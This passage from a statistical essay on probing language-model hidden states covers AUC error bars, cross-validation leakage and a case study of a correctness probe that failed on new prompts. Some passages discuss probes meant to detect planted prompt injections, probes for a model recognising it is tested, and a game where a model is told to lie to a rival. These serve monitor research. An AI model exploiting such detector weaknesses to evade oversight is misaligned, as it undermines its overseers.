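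With more points than that, separation depends on luck. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents a result called Cover's theorem, which gives the chance that a boundary through the origin can separate n points with random labels:

P = 2¹⁻ⁿ Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k = 0 to d − 1

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The chance is 1 when n ≤ d and exactly one half when n = 2d. When d is large, the chance drops from almost 1 to almost 0 near n = 2d, so a probe on Llama-3.1-8B can usually fit about 8,000 random labels.

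Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) showed this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using a model that reads screenshots and operates websites. Their probe was meant to detect malicious instructions planted in a page. It combined hidden states from several layers and positions into 107,520 entries per step, and its training data came from only 48 browsing sessions. When they shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe, its training AUC was still 1.000, but its AUC on held-out sessions with the real labels was 0.492.

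If the training data are separable, the logistic loss keeps falling as w gets longer, so without a penalty the fit never converges. The penalty λ keeps w finite and also affects its direction. A very strong penalty turns w towards the difference between the two class averages. The strength of the penalty may matter little when the signal is strong. With the real labels, Li and colleagues varied it over five orders of magnitude, and the test AUC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998.

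### How much signal 100 examples can recover

A probe trained on few examples can also miss an existing signal. How much it misses is easiest to calculate for a difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call "mass-mean". Suppose that within each class the d entries of the hidden state vary independently with variance 1. The best direction is then the true difference between the class averages, δ, which has length D.

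The researcher doesn't know δ and has to estimate it from n₁ true and n₀ false responses. In each entry, the estimate has an error with variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. The errors are small, but there are d of them, and their squares add up to about d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). Since they point in random directions, they are nearly at right angles to δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimated direction is about D² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), and its cosine with the best direction is

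c ≈ D / √( D² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

The probe's AUC on new data of the same kind is then Φ(c·D/√2), as before.

Take D = 2.33, for which the best direction has an AUC of 0.95, and 58 true and 42 false responses. With d = 1,500, the errors contribute about 61.6 to the squared length and the signal only 5.4. The cosine is 0.28, and the AUC is about 0.68. The table shows how this changes with the number of dimensions and examples, keeping 58% of the responses true:

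| Examples | 100 dimensions | 1,500 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) proves that errors in estimating the averages of many features can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

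Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with little variation add little error, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of entries. If the effective number is 100, the probe in the example reaches an AUC of 0.89. Researchers rarely know this number, so an AUC of 0.68 from 100 examples could mean a weak signal or a strong one that the probe needs more examples to learn.

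Training on different numbers of examples can help tell these cases apart. With 1,500 dimensions and D = 2.33, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.63 from 50 examples, 0.68 from 100 and 0.74 from 200. If the signal were weak and the probe had already found it, the AUC would hardly change with more examples. But the predicted differences are about as large as the measurement error of an AUC on 100 responses.

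### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a formula for that error. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the standard error is the square root of

[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula needs these terms because many of the n₁n₀ pairs share a response, so the pairs are not independent.

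Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.70 on 60 true and 40 false responses. Then Q₁ = 0.538, Q₂ = 0.576, and the standard error is 0.052. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.60 to 0.80. With ten times as many responses in each class, it would run from 0.67 to 0.73. The interval's width depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 10 true and 90 false responses, still 100 in total, the interval would run from 0.51 to 0.89.

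The formula uses only the AUC and the class sizes, but it works well in practice. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses the full set of scores, on forty real classification problems and found close agreement. The two largest disagreements were on problems with only 8 and 16 positives.

It also assumes that the examples are independent and the probe is fixed. Cross-validation breaks the second assumption because each fold has its own probe. With 100 responses and five folds, any two probes share 60 of their 80 training responses, so an unlucky set of examples affects several folds at once. Every response is also used for both training and testing. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can estimate the resulting variance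 without bias for every kind of data.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case much like a small probing study, with 90 examples and 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Standard 90% intervals for the error rate missed the true value 31% of the time, and had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring that down to the intended 10%. If the same factor applied to the AUC of 0.70 above, its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found that cross-validated accuracy on 100 examples was often wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Varoquaux also warns against using the spread between folds as an error bar, since it underestimates the uncertainty.

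Another problem is that cross-validation estimates the average performance of models trained on datasets of the same size, not the performance of the one model fitted to the data at hand. Bates and colleagues prove this for ordinary linear regression. A researcher usually refits the probe on all 100 responses before using it, and the cross-validation score gives little information about whether that particular probe is better or worse than average.

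Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the probe on one response at a time, can also make an uninformative probe look worse than chance. Suppose half of 100 responses are true and the hidden states carry no information, so the probe learns only the share of true responses in its training data. That share is 49/99 when the left-out response is true and 50/99 when it is false. Every true response therefore scores below every false one, and the AUC is 0. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect and finds a weaker form of it when the test set has more than one example. Using folds that all have the same share of true responses avoids it.

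### The same question on both sides of a split

Leakage between training and test data can make a cross-validation score too high on average, whereas wide error bars only mean that the score is uncertain. For example, if questions about the same people appear in both sets, a probe can score well by identifying people about whom the model tends to give wrong answers.

Duplicates are an extreme case. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUC close to 1.0 in a control experiment designed to contain no signal. Some hidden states in the dataset were exact copies of each other, and the random split had put copies in both the training and test sets.

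The remedy is to keep all responses that share a question, template, person or source document in the same fold. How much this lowers the score varies. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about financial documents, letting a document appear in both the training and test data raised the AUC by at most 0.03. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping the variants of each problem changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Confidence intervals need the same grouping. Li and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling whole browsing sessions, because steps within a session resemble one another.

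Leakage can also push a score below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts the model's memory. The dataset contained two versions of each passage, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. A random split often put one version in training and the other in testing. The hidden states of the two versions were almost the same but their labels were opposite, so the probe usually gave the test version the wrong label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, and it rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split.

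Datasets without explicit pairs can have the same problem if each subject has equal numbers of true and false statements. Suppose five of ten statements about Brazil are true, and a random split puts all five in the training set along with three false ones. A probe may then learn that statements about Brazil tend to be true, but the two left for testing are both false. A cross-validation score well below 0.5 can therefore result from the split rather than a real inversion. Grouping by subject removes the effect of the split but not a real inversion, so it can distinguish the two.

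### Choosing the layer on the test folds

Reporting the highest cross-validation score among 32 layers biases the result upward, because the test folds were used to choose the layer. Suppose none of the layers carries any signal, and there are again 60 true and 40 false responses. Each AUC then has a standard error of about 0.06. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 would average 0.62 rather than 0.5. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller.

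Nested cross-validation avoids this by making the choice inside each training set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it to choose the penalty. To score one of five folds, the procedure is:

1. Set that fold aside.
2. For each of eight penalties, train on three of the remaining folds and compute the AUC on the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been the test fold.
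3. Choose the penalty with the highest average AUC, and refit the probe on all four folds.
4. Score the fold from step 1 with this probe.

The layer can be chosen in the same way. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) chooses the layer and the penalty together. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than one layer.

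Nested cross-validation may make no difference when there is plenty of data and a strong signal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, probed a small model on 1,200 logic problems with 30 underlying structures, holding out one structure at a time. Their probe had an AUC of 0.964, they selected layer 18 in all 30 folds, and the nested and ordinary scores differed by no more than 0.001. With 100 examples and a weak signal, the choice of layer is much more likely to depend on noise.

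### Trying many variants and reporting one

Nested cross-validation covers only the choices that a program makes inside the folds. Researchers also try different tokens, prompts, labelling rules and ways of scaling the data, and may report only the version that worked. Varoquaux tested how much this can matter on brain scans, with labels arranged so that no classifier should beat 50%. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing scored between 44% and 52% on all twelve scanning sessions. On subsets of four sessions, the highest score was 71%.

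Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied difference-of-means probes meant to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël varied details that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, far more than the differences between the models being compared did.

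The best remedy is to choose the whole procedure in advance and test it once on data not used to develop it. If there is too little data for that, reporting every variant's score at least lets readers see how unusual the best one is.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels can show how much of a score comes from the fitting procedure. The researcher shuffles them many times, reruns the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer, and compares the real score with the shuffled scores. If shuffled labels often produce a score of 0.62, a real score of 0.63 is weak evidence of a signal.

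One shuffle, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, is not enough. Yen applied random directions to 170 claims that a model had extracted from biographies with altered dates. The model had restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. For a useless probe on groups of this size, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.59 for the AUC. At the last layer, the AUCs of random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which examples are sampled. If the two groups differ strongly along many directions, a random direction is likely to pick up some of the difference, which can move its AUC well above or below 0.5. Yen's probe, trained on the passages with swapped answers, had an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. Whether this beat random directions after a correction for testing 21 layers depended on how Yen drew the random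 directions.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding check. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task selectivity:

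| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag.

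Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. Most sentences, unlike words, appear only once, so a random label for each sentence can't be predicted on new ones. One possible adaptation is to assign random labels to something that recurs across sentences. In a set of statements about cities, for example, each country could get a random label that applies to all its statements. If a probe can predict these labels on held-out statements, the split allows it to succeed by recognising countries. Shuffling the labels of individual statements would not reveal this, because statements about the same country would no longer share a label.

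### Decodable does not mean used

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe reads, as Levinstein and Herrmann also argued. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing and describes experiments he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data where some linguistic property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

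Someone who only wants to flag wrong answers may not care whether the model uses the signal the probe detects. Supporting the claim that the model relies on a representation of truth requires intervening on the hidden states, as Marks and Tegmark did.

### A cue shared by the whole dataset

None of these checks can detect a cue that correlates with the label throughout the dataset. Shuffling the labels removes their correlation with both the cue and the intended property, so the AUC falls to 0.5 whichever one the probe was using. *Confidently Wrong* reports an AUC of about 0.5 with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.625 on the real labels when it used hidden states from a copy of the model with random weights. Those hidden states still depend on the text, so the probe could use surface features that happened to correlate with correctness.

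Noël found a similar problem in a widely used dataset for measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested. Its positive examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and its negative examples are requests from real users, so form alone largely separates them. Directions built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Li and colleagues' probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998, on browsing sessions absent from its training data. They then replaced the text on the banners with scrambled letters, and the same probe separated these meaningless banners from clean screenshots with the same AUC. Its AUC for ranking malicious banners above scrambled ones was 0.489. Harmless instructions such as "Click OK to dismiss this onboarding tip now" scored somewhat lower than malicious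 ones, with an AUC of 0.718 between the two, so the probe may have picked up some meaning. But splitting the data by session could not have revealed how much the probe relied on the mere presence of text, because every malicious example in both the training and test sets had a banner containing text.

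## Testing on newly written prompts: a probe that passed and then failed

Cross-validation can't detect a cue that correlates with the labels throughout a dataset. A test on newly written prompts often can, because the cue may be missing there. Sadasivan's French-cooking probe passed cross-validation but was clearly no use on newly written prompts, and the study doesn't establish why.

### A probe meant to make a model hedge

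The main model was Gemma 4 E2B, which Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents as a model for phones and other small devices, with an "effective" size of two billion parameters. Sadasivan had it answer 100 questions about French cooking. An answer counted as correct if it covered at least half the claims on a checklist for that question. DeepSeek V3.2, another language model, classified each answer as assertive or hedged:

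| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 53 | 5 |
| **Wrong** | 38 | 4 |

The model sounded assertive in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones, so its tone was almost no help in telling them apart. Only nine answers were hedged, so the true gap could be about ten percentage points in either direction, but the model stated most of its errors confidently.

Sadasivan wanted the model to hedge more when it was wrong, without retraining it. A logistic regression probe would estimate the chance that the answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the final token. If the estimate fell below a cut-off, a program would put a hedging phrase in front of the answer. Sadasivan measured success by "assertion asymmetry", the share of wrong answers that sound assertive minus the share of correct answers that do. It was −0.009 without the probe, and the target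 was −0.15 or lower.

### The five checks

In the same project, a 15-point gain on a coding test had turned into an 8-point loss once the model could write longer answers. Sadasivan therefore ran five checks on the probe.

The first test was five-fold cross-validation on the 100 answers, 58 of which were correct. The probe comfortably passed on both measures, with an AUC of 0.683 and, at a cut-off of 0.70, an assertion asymmetry of −0.341.

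For the second check, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 193 new cooking prompts, each with a checklist of three to five required claims. The same copy of Gemma answered them, and the same judge graded the answers. Sadasivan then trained the probe on all 100 old answers and used it to score the new ones. The pass mark was an AUC of 0.63. The probe reached 0.509 with the usual penalty on large weights and 0.516 with a stronger one. The best assertion asymmetry was −0.043.

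Perhaps correctness was the wrong target. For the third check, a judge graded the same responses on five qualities using a written rubric, and Sadasivan trained a new probe for each. Sadasivan gives no error bars, so the intervals below come from applying Hanley and McNeil's standard-error formula to the published counts:

| Quality | Positive labels, old and new | Cross-validation AUC | AUC on new prompts | 95% interval on new prompts |
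|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 49 of 100, 101 of 193 | 0.533 | 0.480 | 0.40–0.56 |
| Appropriate hedging | 79 of 100, 123 of 193 | 0.599 | 0.515 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Teaching style | 81 of 100, 147 of 193 | 0.481 | 0.439 | 0.34–0.54 |
| Self-checking | 26 of 100, 76 of 193 | 0.594 | 0.518 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Completeness | 47 of 100, 130 of 193 | 0.510 | 0.442 | 0.35–0.53 |

The fourth check used the checklist labels again and averaged the hidden states of the last four layers instead of using only the last layer. The AUC on the new prompts rose to 0.557, still below the pass mark.

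The fifth repeated the procedure with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model from a different family. Its probe had an AUC of 0.519 on the new prompts. SmolLM2 answered 56 of the 100 old questions correctly, but only 9 of the 193 new ones.

Sadasivan describes two failure modes. Gemma had a "single output distribution". Five correct and five wrong answers were all long, confident essays with the same kinds of opening and the same structure. SmolLM2 had a "capability cliff", a sudden drop in the share of questions it could answer.

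Sadasivan also proposes a more general cause, which is that in models this small, the hidden state at the final token encodes "stylistic closure" rather than whether the content is true. Sadasivan paraphrases this state as "I have finished producing a verbose confident answer about cooking", which would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

### How much of the drop could be chance

Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives standard errors for the checklist results:

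| Test | Correct | Wrong | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, cross-validation | 58 | 42 | 0.683 | 0.053 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Gemma, new prompts | 55 | 138 | 0.516 | 0.046 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Gemma, new prompts, four layers averaged | 55 | 138 | 0.557 | 0.047 | 0.47–0.65 |
| SmolLM2, new prompts | 9 | 184 | 0.519 | 0.100 | 0.32–0.71 |

Gemma's AUC fell by 0.167, which is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. If nothing had changed, a drop this large would occur less than 2% of the time. But the usual formula understates the standard error of a cross-validation score. If that score's true standard error is 1.6 times as large, as in Bates and colleagues' simulation, the drop is only 1.7 standard errors. The size of the drop is therefore quite uncertain. It is much clearer that the probe didn't work on the new prompts, since even the top of the interval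 for its AUC there, 0.61, is below the pass mark.

The small training set can't explain the drop by itself, because the probe that failed had trained on 100 answers, while each cross-validation probe had trained on only 80.

Averaging four layers may or may not have helped. The improvement of 0.04 is smaller than the standard error of either AUC, but both AUCs come from the same responses, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those standard errors suggest. Sadasivan attributes the remaining signal to "a soft style correlate", but a useless probe could reach an AUC of 0.557 by chance.

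The SmolLM2 result is hard to count as a second instance of the same failure. It rests on nine correct answers, too few to distinguish a probe that ranks answers backwards from one as good as Gemma's appeared to be in cross-validation. Sadasivan also gives no cross-validation AUC for SmolLM2, so we don't know whether its probe appeared to work before it was tested on the new prompts.

Sadasivan does recognise the problem in another SmolLM2 figure. The best assertion asymmetry, −0.188, met the target, but Sadasivan rejects it because there were so few correct answers. A simple calculation supports this. If a cut-off let through 81% of answers at random, all nine correct answers would pass with probability 0.81⁹, or about 15%, and the asymmetry would then be about −0.19. Since −0.188 was the best result over several cut-offs, luck is enough to explain it.

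In a plot of SmolLM2's hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, Sadasivan sees no separation between correct and wrong answers. This adds little evidence, because a probe can use any direction, and correct and wrong answers could easily differ along one in which the hidden states vary much less.

Three of the five rubric probes had AUCs below 0.5 on new prompts, which is consistent with chance. All five intervals include 0.5, and the two lowest AUCs are only 1.2 and 1.3 standard errors below it. If five probes had no predictive power and independent errors, three or more would have AUCs below 0.5 half the time. Sadasivan takes the low AUCs as a sign that the probes detect topic, length or category, and that these features correlate with the labels in the opposite direction in the new batch, but the results don't support such a reversal. None of the five had a cross-validation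 AUC clearly above chance, so they had little predictive power to lose on new prompts.

### Were the new prompts the same kind of prompt?

The share of correct answers fell from 58% on the old prompts to 28.5% on the new ones, a drop of 4.9 standard errors, although Sadasivan describes both sets as coming from the same distribution. The evidence that the two sets differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the AUC fell.

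The new prompts deliberately came from a different generator, as Sadasivan recommends, so that a probe couldn't pass by relying on one generator's habits. This made the test stricter but a failure harder to interpret, because the difficulty of the questions changed along with the generator.

A change in which questions are hard can reduce the AUC, although a lower positive rate alone can't. Suppose half the old questions were about sauces and half about pastry, and the model got 38 of the 50 sauce questions right but only 20 of the 50 pastry questions. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUC of 0.685 on these questions, almost exactly the reported figure. If the new questions on both topics were equally hard, the same probe's AUC would drop to 0.5. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a probe can get a score like Sadasivan's without any information about whether a particular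 answer is right.

The meaning of "correct" may have changed as well. Under the rubric, 49% of the old answers and 52% of the new ones were rated factually accurate, while the share that passed the checklists fell from 58% to 28.5%. If the questions had only become harder, the rubric ratings should have fallen somewhat too. The new checklists may have been stricter, or the rubric may have been too lenient to reflect the additional errors. Either way, the probe may have been tested against a different standard from the one it was trained to predict.

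On the same responses from the first batch, the probe's cross-validation AUC was 0.683 with the checklist labels but 0.533 with the rubric's labels for factual accuracy. Either the probe had picked up something specific to passing the checklist, or one of the two scores was partly luck.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with long answers. The researchers trained a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to predict how another language model would grade its answers to biomedical questions. The network scored 0.69 against that model's grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, but −0.08 against AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference. Both measures graded the same kind of answer, so a probe for "correctness" may do well under one definition and fail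 under another even when the prompts don't change.

The lower positive rate would also have disrupted the hedging rule, even if the probe had still ranked answers as well as before. Suppose the positive rate had fallen from 58% to 28.5%, but the hidden states of correct and wrong answers had kept the same distributions. By Bayes' rule, an answer that the probe gave a 70% chance of being correct would have had about a 40% chance, and the program would not have hedged it.

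### Does "stylistic closure" explain the failure?

Sadasivan's hypothesis could explain the score of 0.516, but not the cross-validation score of 0.683. If the final hidden state encoded only that a confident essay had ended, the probe should have been near chance in cross-validation too. Unless the 0.683 was luck, the hidden states in the first batch contained something that correlated with the labels. Topic, length and category, which Sadasivan mentions when discussing the below-chance results, are plausible candidates.

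The similar wording of the answers doesn't explain why the probe failed. The probe was built to detect errors that the wording doesn't reveal, and whatever the final hidden states have in common doesn't affect the AUC. The impression that the answers sounded alike is also based on only ten answers.

To show that the final token carries style rather than correctness, Sadasivan would have needed a probe for style. One could label the answers by a visible property, such as whether they use numbered steps, and train a probe for it at the final token. If that probe worked on new prompts while the correctness probe failed, the hypothesis would gain some support. It would gain more if a probe could detect correctness elsewhere in the same answers. To test this, an annotator could mark the sentence that addresses each checklist item, and one could train a probe on the hidden state at the end of that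 sentence. If this probe worked while the one at the final token failed, that would suggest that the information had faded by the end of the essay.

If the probe failed in both places, the more likely explanation would be that the model never represented whether its claims were right. A two-billion-parameter model may not know much about French cooking, in which case no choice of token would help.

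The choice of layer is another open question. Sadasivan says that averaging the last four layers rules out a wrong choice of layer, but all four are close to the output. Stacey and colleagues found that most layers performed about equally well on data like the training data, while the early and final layers did much worse on other data. For example, on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, their middle-layer classifier fell from 0.63 to 0.46 when its training data came from a mixture of other datasets, while the last-layer classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.26. A last-layer probe could therefore score reasonably well in cross-validation and then drop more than a middle-layer probe would on other data.

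The comparison of tokens is also relevant, though less decisive. Classifiers that used the last response token did about as well as those that averaged over the response when the training and test data were alike (0.57 and 0.58). When the training data came from a different task, last-token classifiers scored 0.09, compared with 0.25 for averaging and 0.20 for a randomly chosen response token. But the last token had no such disadvantage under the milder shift to a mixture of other datasets, so this weakness may not explain a failure on new prompts of the same kind.

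Sadasivan acknowledges several of these gaps. The study didn't test probes at individual earlier tokens or non-linear probes, its results depend on the judge, and larger models may behave differently. Given these limits, its conclusion that small models' final hidden states carry no correctness direction that a linear probe can read seems too broad. The experiments show only that one direction, learned from the final-layer hidden states of 100 answers, didn't work on one new batch.

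### How many new answers a test needs

The size of the smaller class matters more than the number of prompts. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a fixed prediction model on new patients. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each. For an AUC of 0.6, 100 of each gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, and 250 of each gives about ±0.05.

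Sadasivan's Gemma test had 55 correct answers and the SmolLM2 test had 9. At the same accuracy, getting 100 correct answers would take about 350 prompts for Gemma and over 2,100 for SmolLM2. Writing easier questions would be more sensible for SmolLM2.

Too few positives also make a pass mark unreliable. The chances below assume normally distributed errors and a pass mark of 0.63:

| Class sizes in the test | A useless probe passes | A probe with a true AUC of 0.683 fails |
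|---|---|---|
| 55 correct, 138 wrong (Gemma) | 0.2% | 12% |
| 9 correct, 184 wrong (SmolLM2) | 9% | 30% |

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* warns that many published validation studies in medicine are also too small and can lead to misleading claims about a model's reliability.

### Making the two batches comparable

The two batches need to match in whatever lowered the new batch's positive rate, such as the difficulty of the questions or the strictness of the checklists. Discarding wrong answers from the new batch at random until 58% of the rest were correct would equalize the rates, but it would only leave the test with fewer examples, because the AUC doesn't depend on the positive rate.

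The same person or program should write the checklists for both batches, ideally without knowing which batch a question belongs to. To match difficulty, a researcher can run the model on a large pool of candidate questions and choose old and new batches that it answers correctly equally often. A stricter design samples several answers to each question and keeps one correct and one wrong. This makes exactly half the answers correct and prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising hard questions. The design leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the result applies only to the rest.

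Mishra and colleagues used a similar design for their rewritten medical questions, with one right and one wrong answer for each fact, though they supplied the answers themselves. They also repeated the experiment using a different language model to rewrite the questions. AUC fell by an average of 0.095 in the new styles with the first rewriter and 0.079 with the second, so the result didn't depend much on which model did the rewriting. An equivalent test in Sadasivan's study would have the original generator write some of the new prompts. If the probe worked on those but failed on DeepSeek's, its performance would depend on which model wrote the prompts.

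A classifier can also measure how different two batches of prompts are. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a "membership model", which predicts whether a patient belongs to the original sample or the new one. For a probe, the equivalent is a simple classifier that predicts which batch a prompt came from. If it can't do better than chance on held-out prompts, the batches are probably similar, and testing the probe on the new batch measures what the paper calls reproducibility. If it easily tells the batches apart, the test measures transportability, which is whether the probe works in a related but different setting. A failure then doesn't necessarily mean the probe is unsound, because even a sound probe may fail when the prompts change a lot.

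### Refitting the probe on the new prompts

Even with well-matched batches, an AUC near 0.5 doesn't show whether the signal is absent or the old direction doesn't capture it. The way to find out is again to train a second probe on the new data.

Nieboer and colleagues applied this idea to a model that predicts whether patients with a brain injury will die within six months, using their age, motor responses and pupil reactions. Its AUC was 0.71 on the patients used to develop it. They then tested the original model on 14 other groups of patients and refitted its coefficients in each. Three of the groups show what the comparison adds:

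| Group | Original model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.79 |

In the SLIN group, refitting didn't help, so the old coefficients were not the problem. Those patients were more alike than the original ones, which made them harder to rank. The original model's AUC was almost the same in the SAP group, but better coefficients existed. In HIT I, the original model did slightly better than it had during development. That would normally count as a success, but the model missed much of the available signal.

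For a probe, this procedure needs one change, which is to cross-validate the refitted probe within the new batch, using as many training examples as the old probe had. Nieboer and colleagues could fit three predictors and score them on the same patients with little harm, but a probe with more than a thousand weights would perfectly separate any batch of 193 answers it was fitted to.

Stacey and colleagues found that refitting could recover a signal even under much larger changes of data. On the biomedical questions, the scores from a strongly simplified linear model had a rank correlation of 0.35 with answer quality when the model was trained on the same dataset, and −0.07 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets. They conclude that the information was still there but that its relation to the hidden states had changed. Their plots also show that some of the biomedical answers were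 a bare "yes" or "no", which AlignScore rated low, so a refitted probe could owe part of its performance to detecting that format. Separating these answers from the rest wasn't enough for good performance in this dataset, but a refitted probe's success shows only that something in the new batch predicts the labels.

Refitting can also mislead when the new training examples don't cover the cases in the test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a game in which it was meant to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 versions of the system prompt. Probes refitted for each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe, trained under another version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all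 of them. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. The hidden states still contained the bit, so the low score came from how the refitted probe had generalised. A refitted probe should therefore train on a random part of the new batch, with the same mix of cases as the part used for testing.

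Sadasivan tested the old probe on the new answers but didn't refit it there, so we can't tell from the study whether the signal was missing or the probe's direction was wrong. The hidden states and labels are public, and anyone could refit the probe without a graphics card. This would detect only a fairly strong signal, because five-fold cross-validation on the 193 new answers would train each probe on about 154 of them, around 44 correct. Suppose a difference-of-means probe is fitted on 1,500 independent dimensions. If the best possible AUC were 0.95, the refitted probe would reach about 0.70, which would be easy to distinguish from chance. If the best possible AUC were 0.76, it would reach only about 0.54, and detecting the signal would require many more answers.

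## Comparing the probe with the visible answer and the model's own probabilities

A probe that works on new prompts may still add no information beyond what is visible in the response. If a model's wrong answers tend to break off halfway, the hidden state at the final token probably reflects that, but so does the text. A surface baseline tests for this by training a classifier on the same labels as the probe, using only visible features of the text, such as length and format. A probe's score could also come from the difficulty of the question, or from uncertainty that already shows in the model's output probabilities, and ruling these out requires other baselines.

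### When the text gives the answer away

Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, and trained probes to predict whether each conclusion was correct. Their surface baseline used ten features of the written answer, covering its length, format and completeness. They labelled the answers first with a keyword rule and then with two language models as judges, which agreed on at least 99% of the labels. These are the AUCs in transfer tests, with the judged rows for a model of four billion parameters:

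| Labels | Ten surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the surface features with the hidden states didn't help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot most errors without checking the logic.

The keyword rule scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference conclusion, so it favours long, complete sentences over fragments even when their logic is wrong. Because these labelling errors depend on surface features of the text, they raise a probe's score. A transfer test doesn't expose them, because the same rule labels the new answers. When the judges replaced the rule, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers the rule accepted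 were wrong by the judges' standard.

Villuri and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment can't show that a probe has found information about correctness in the hidden states, because the visible answer explains the probe's success equally well. They don't conclude that the hidden states lacked this information.

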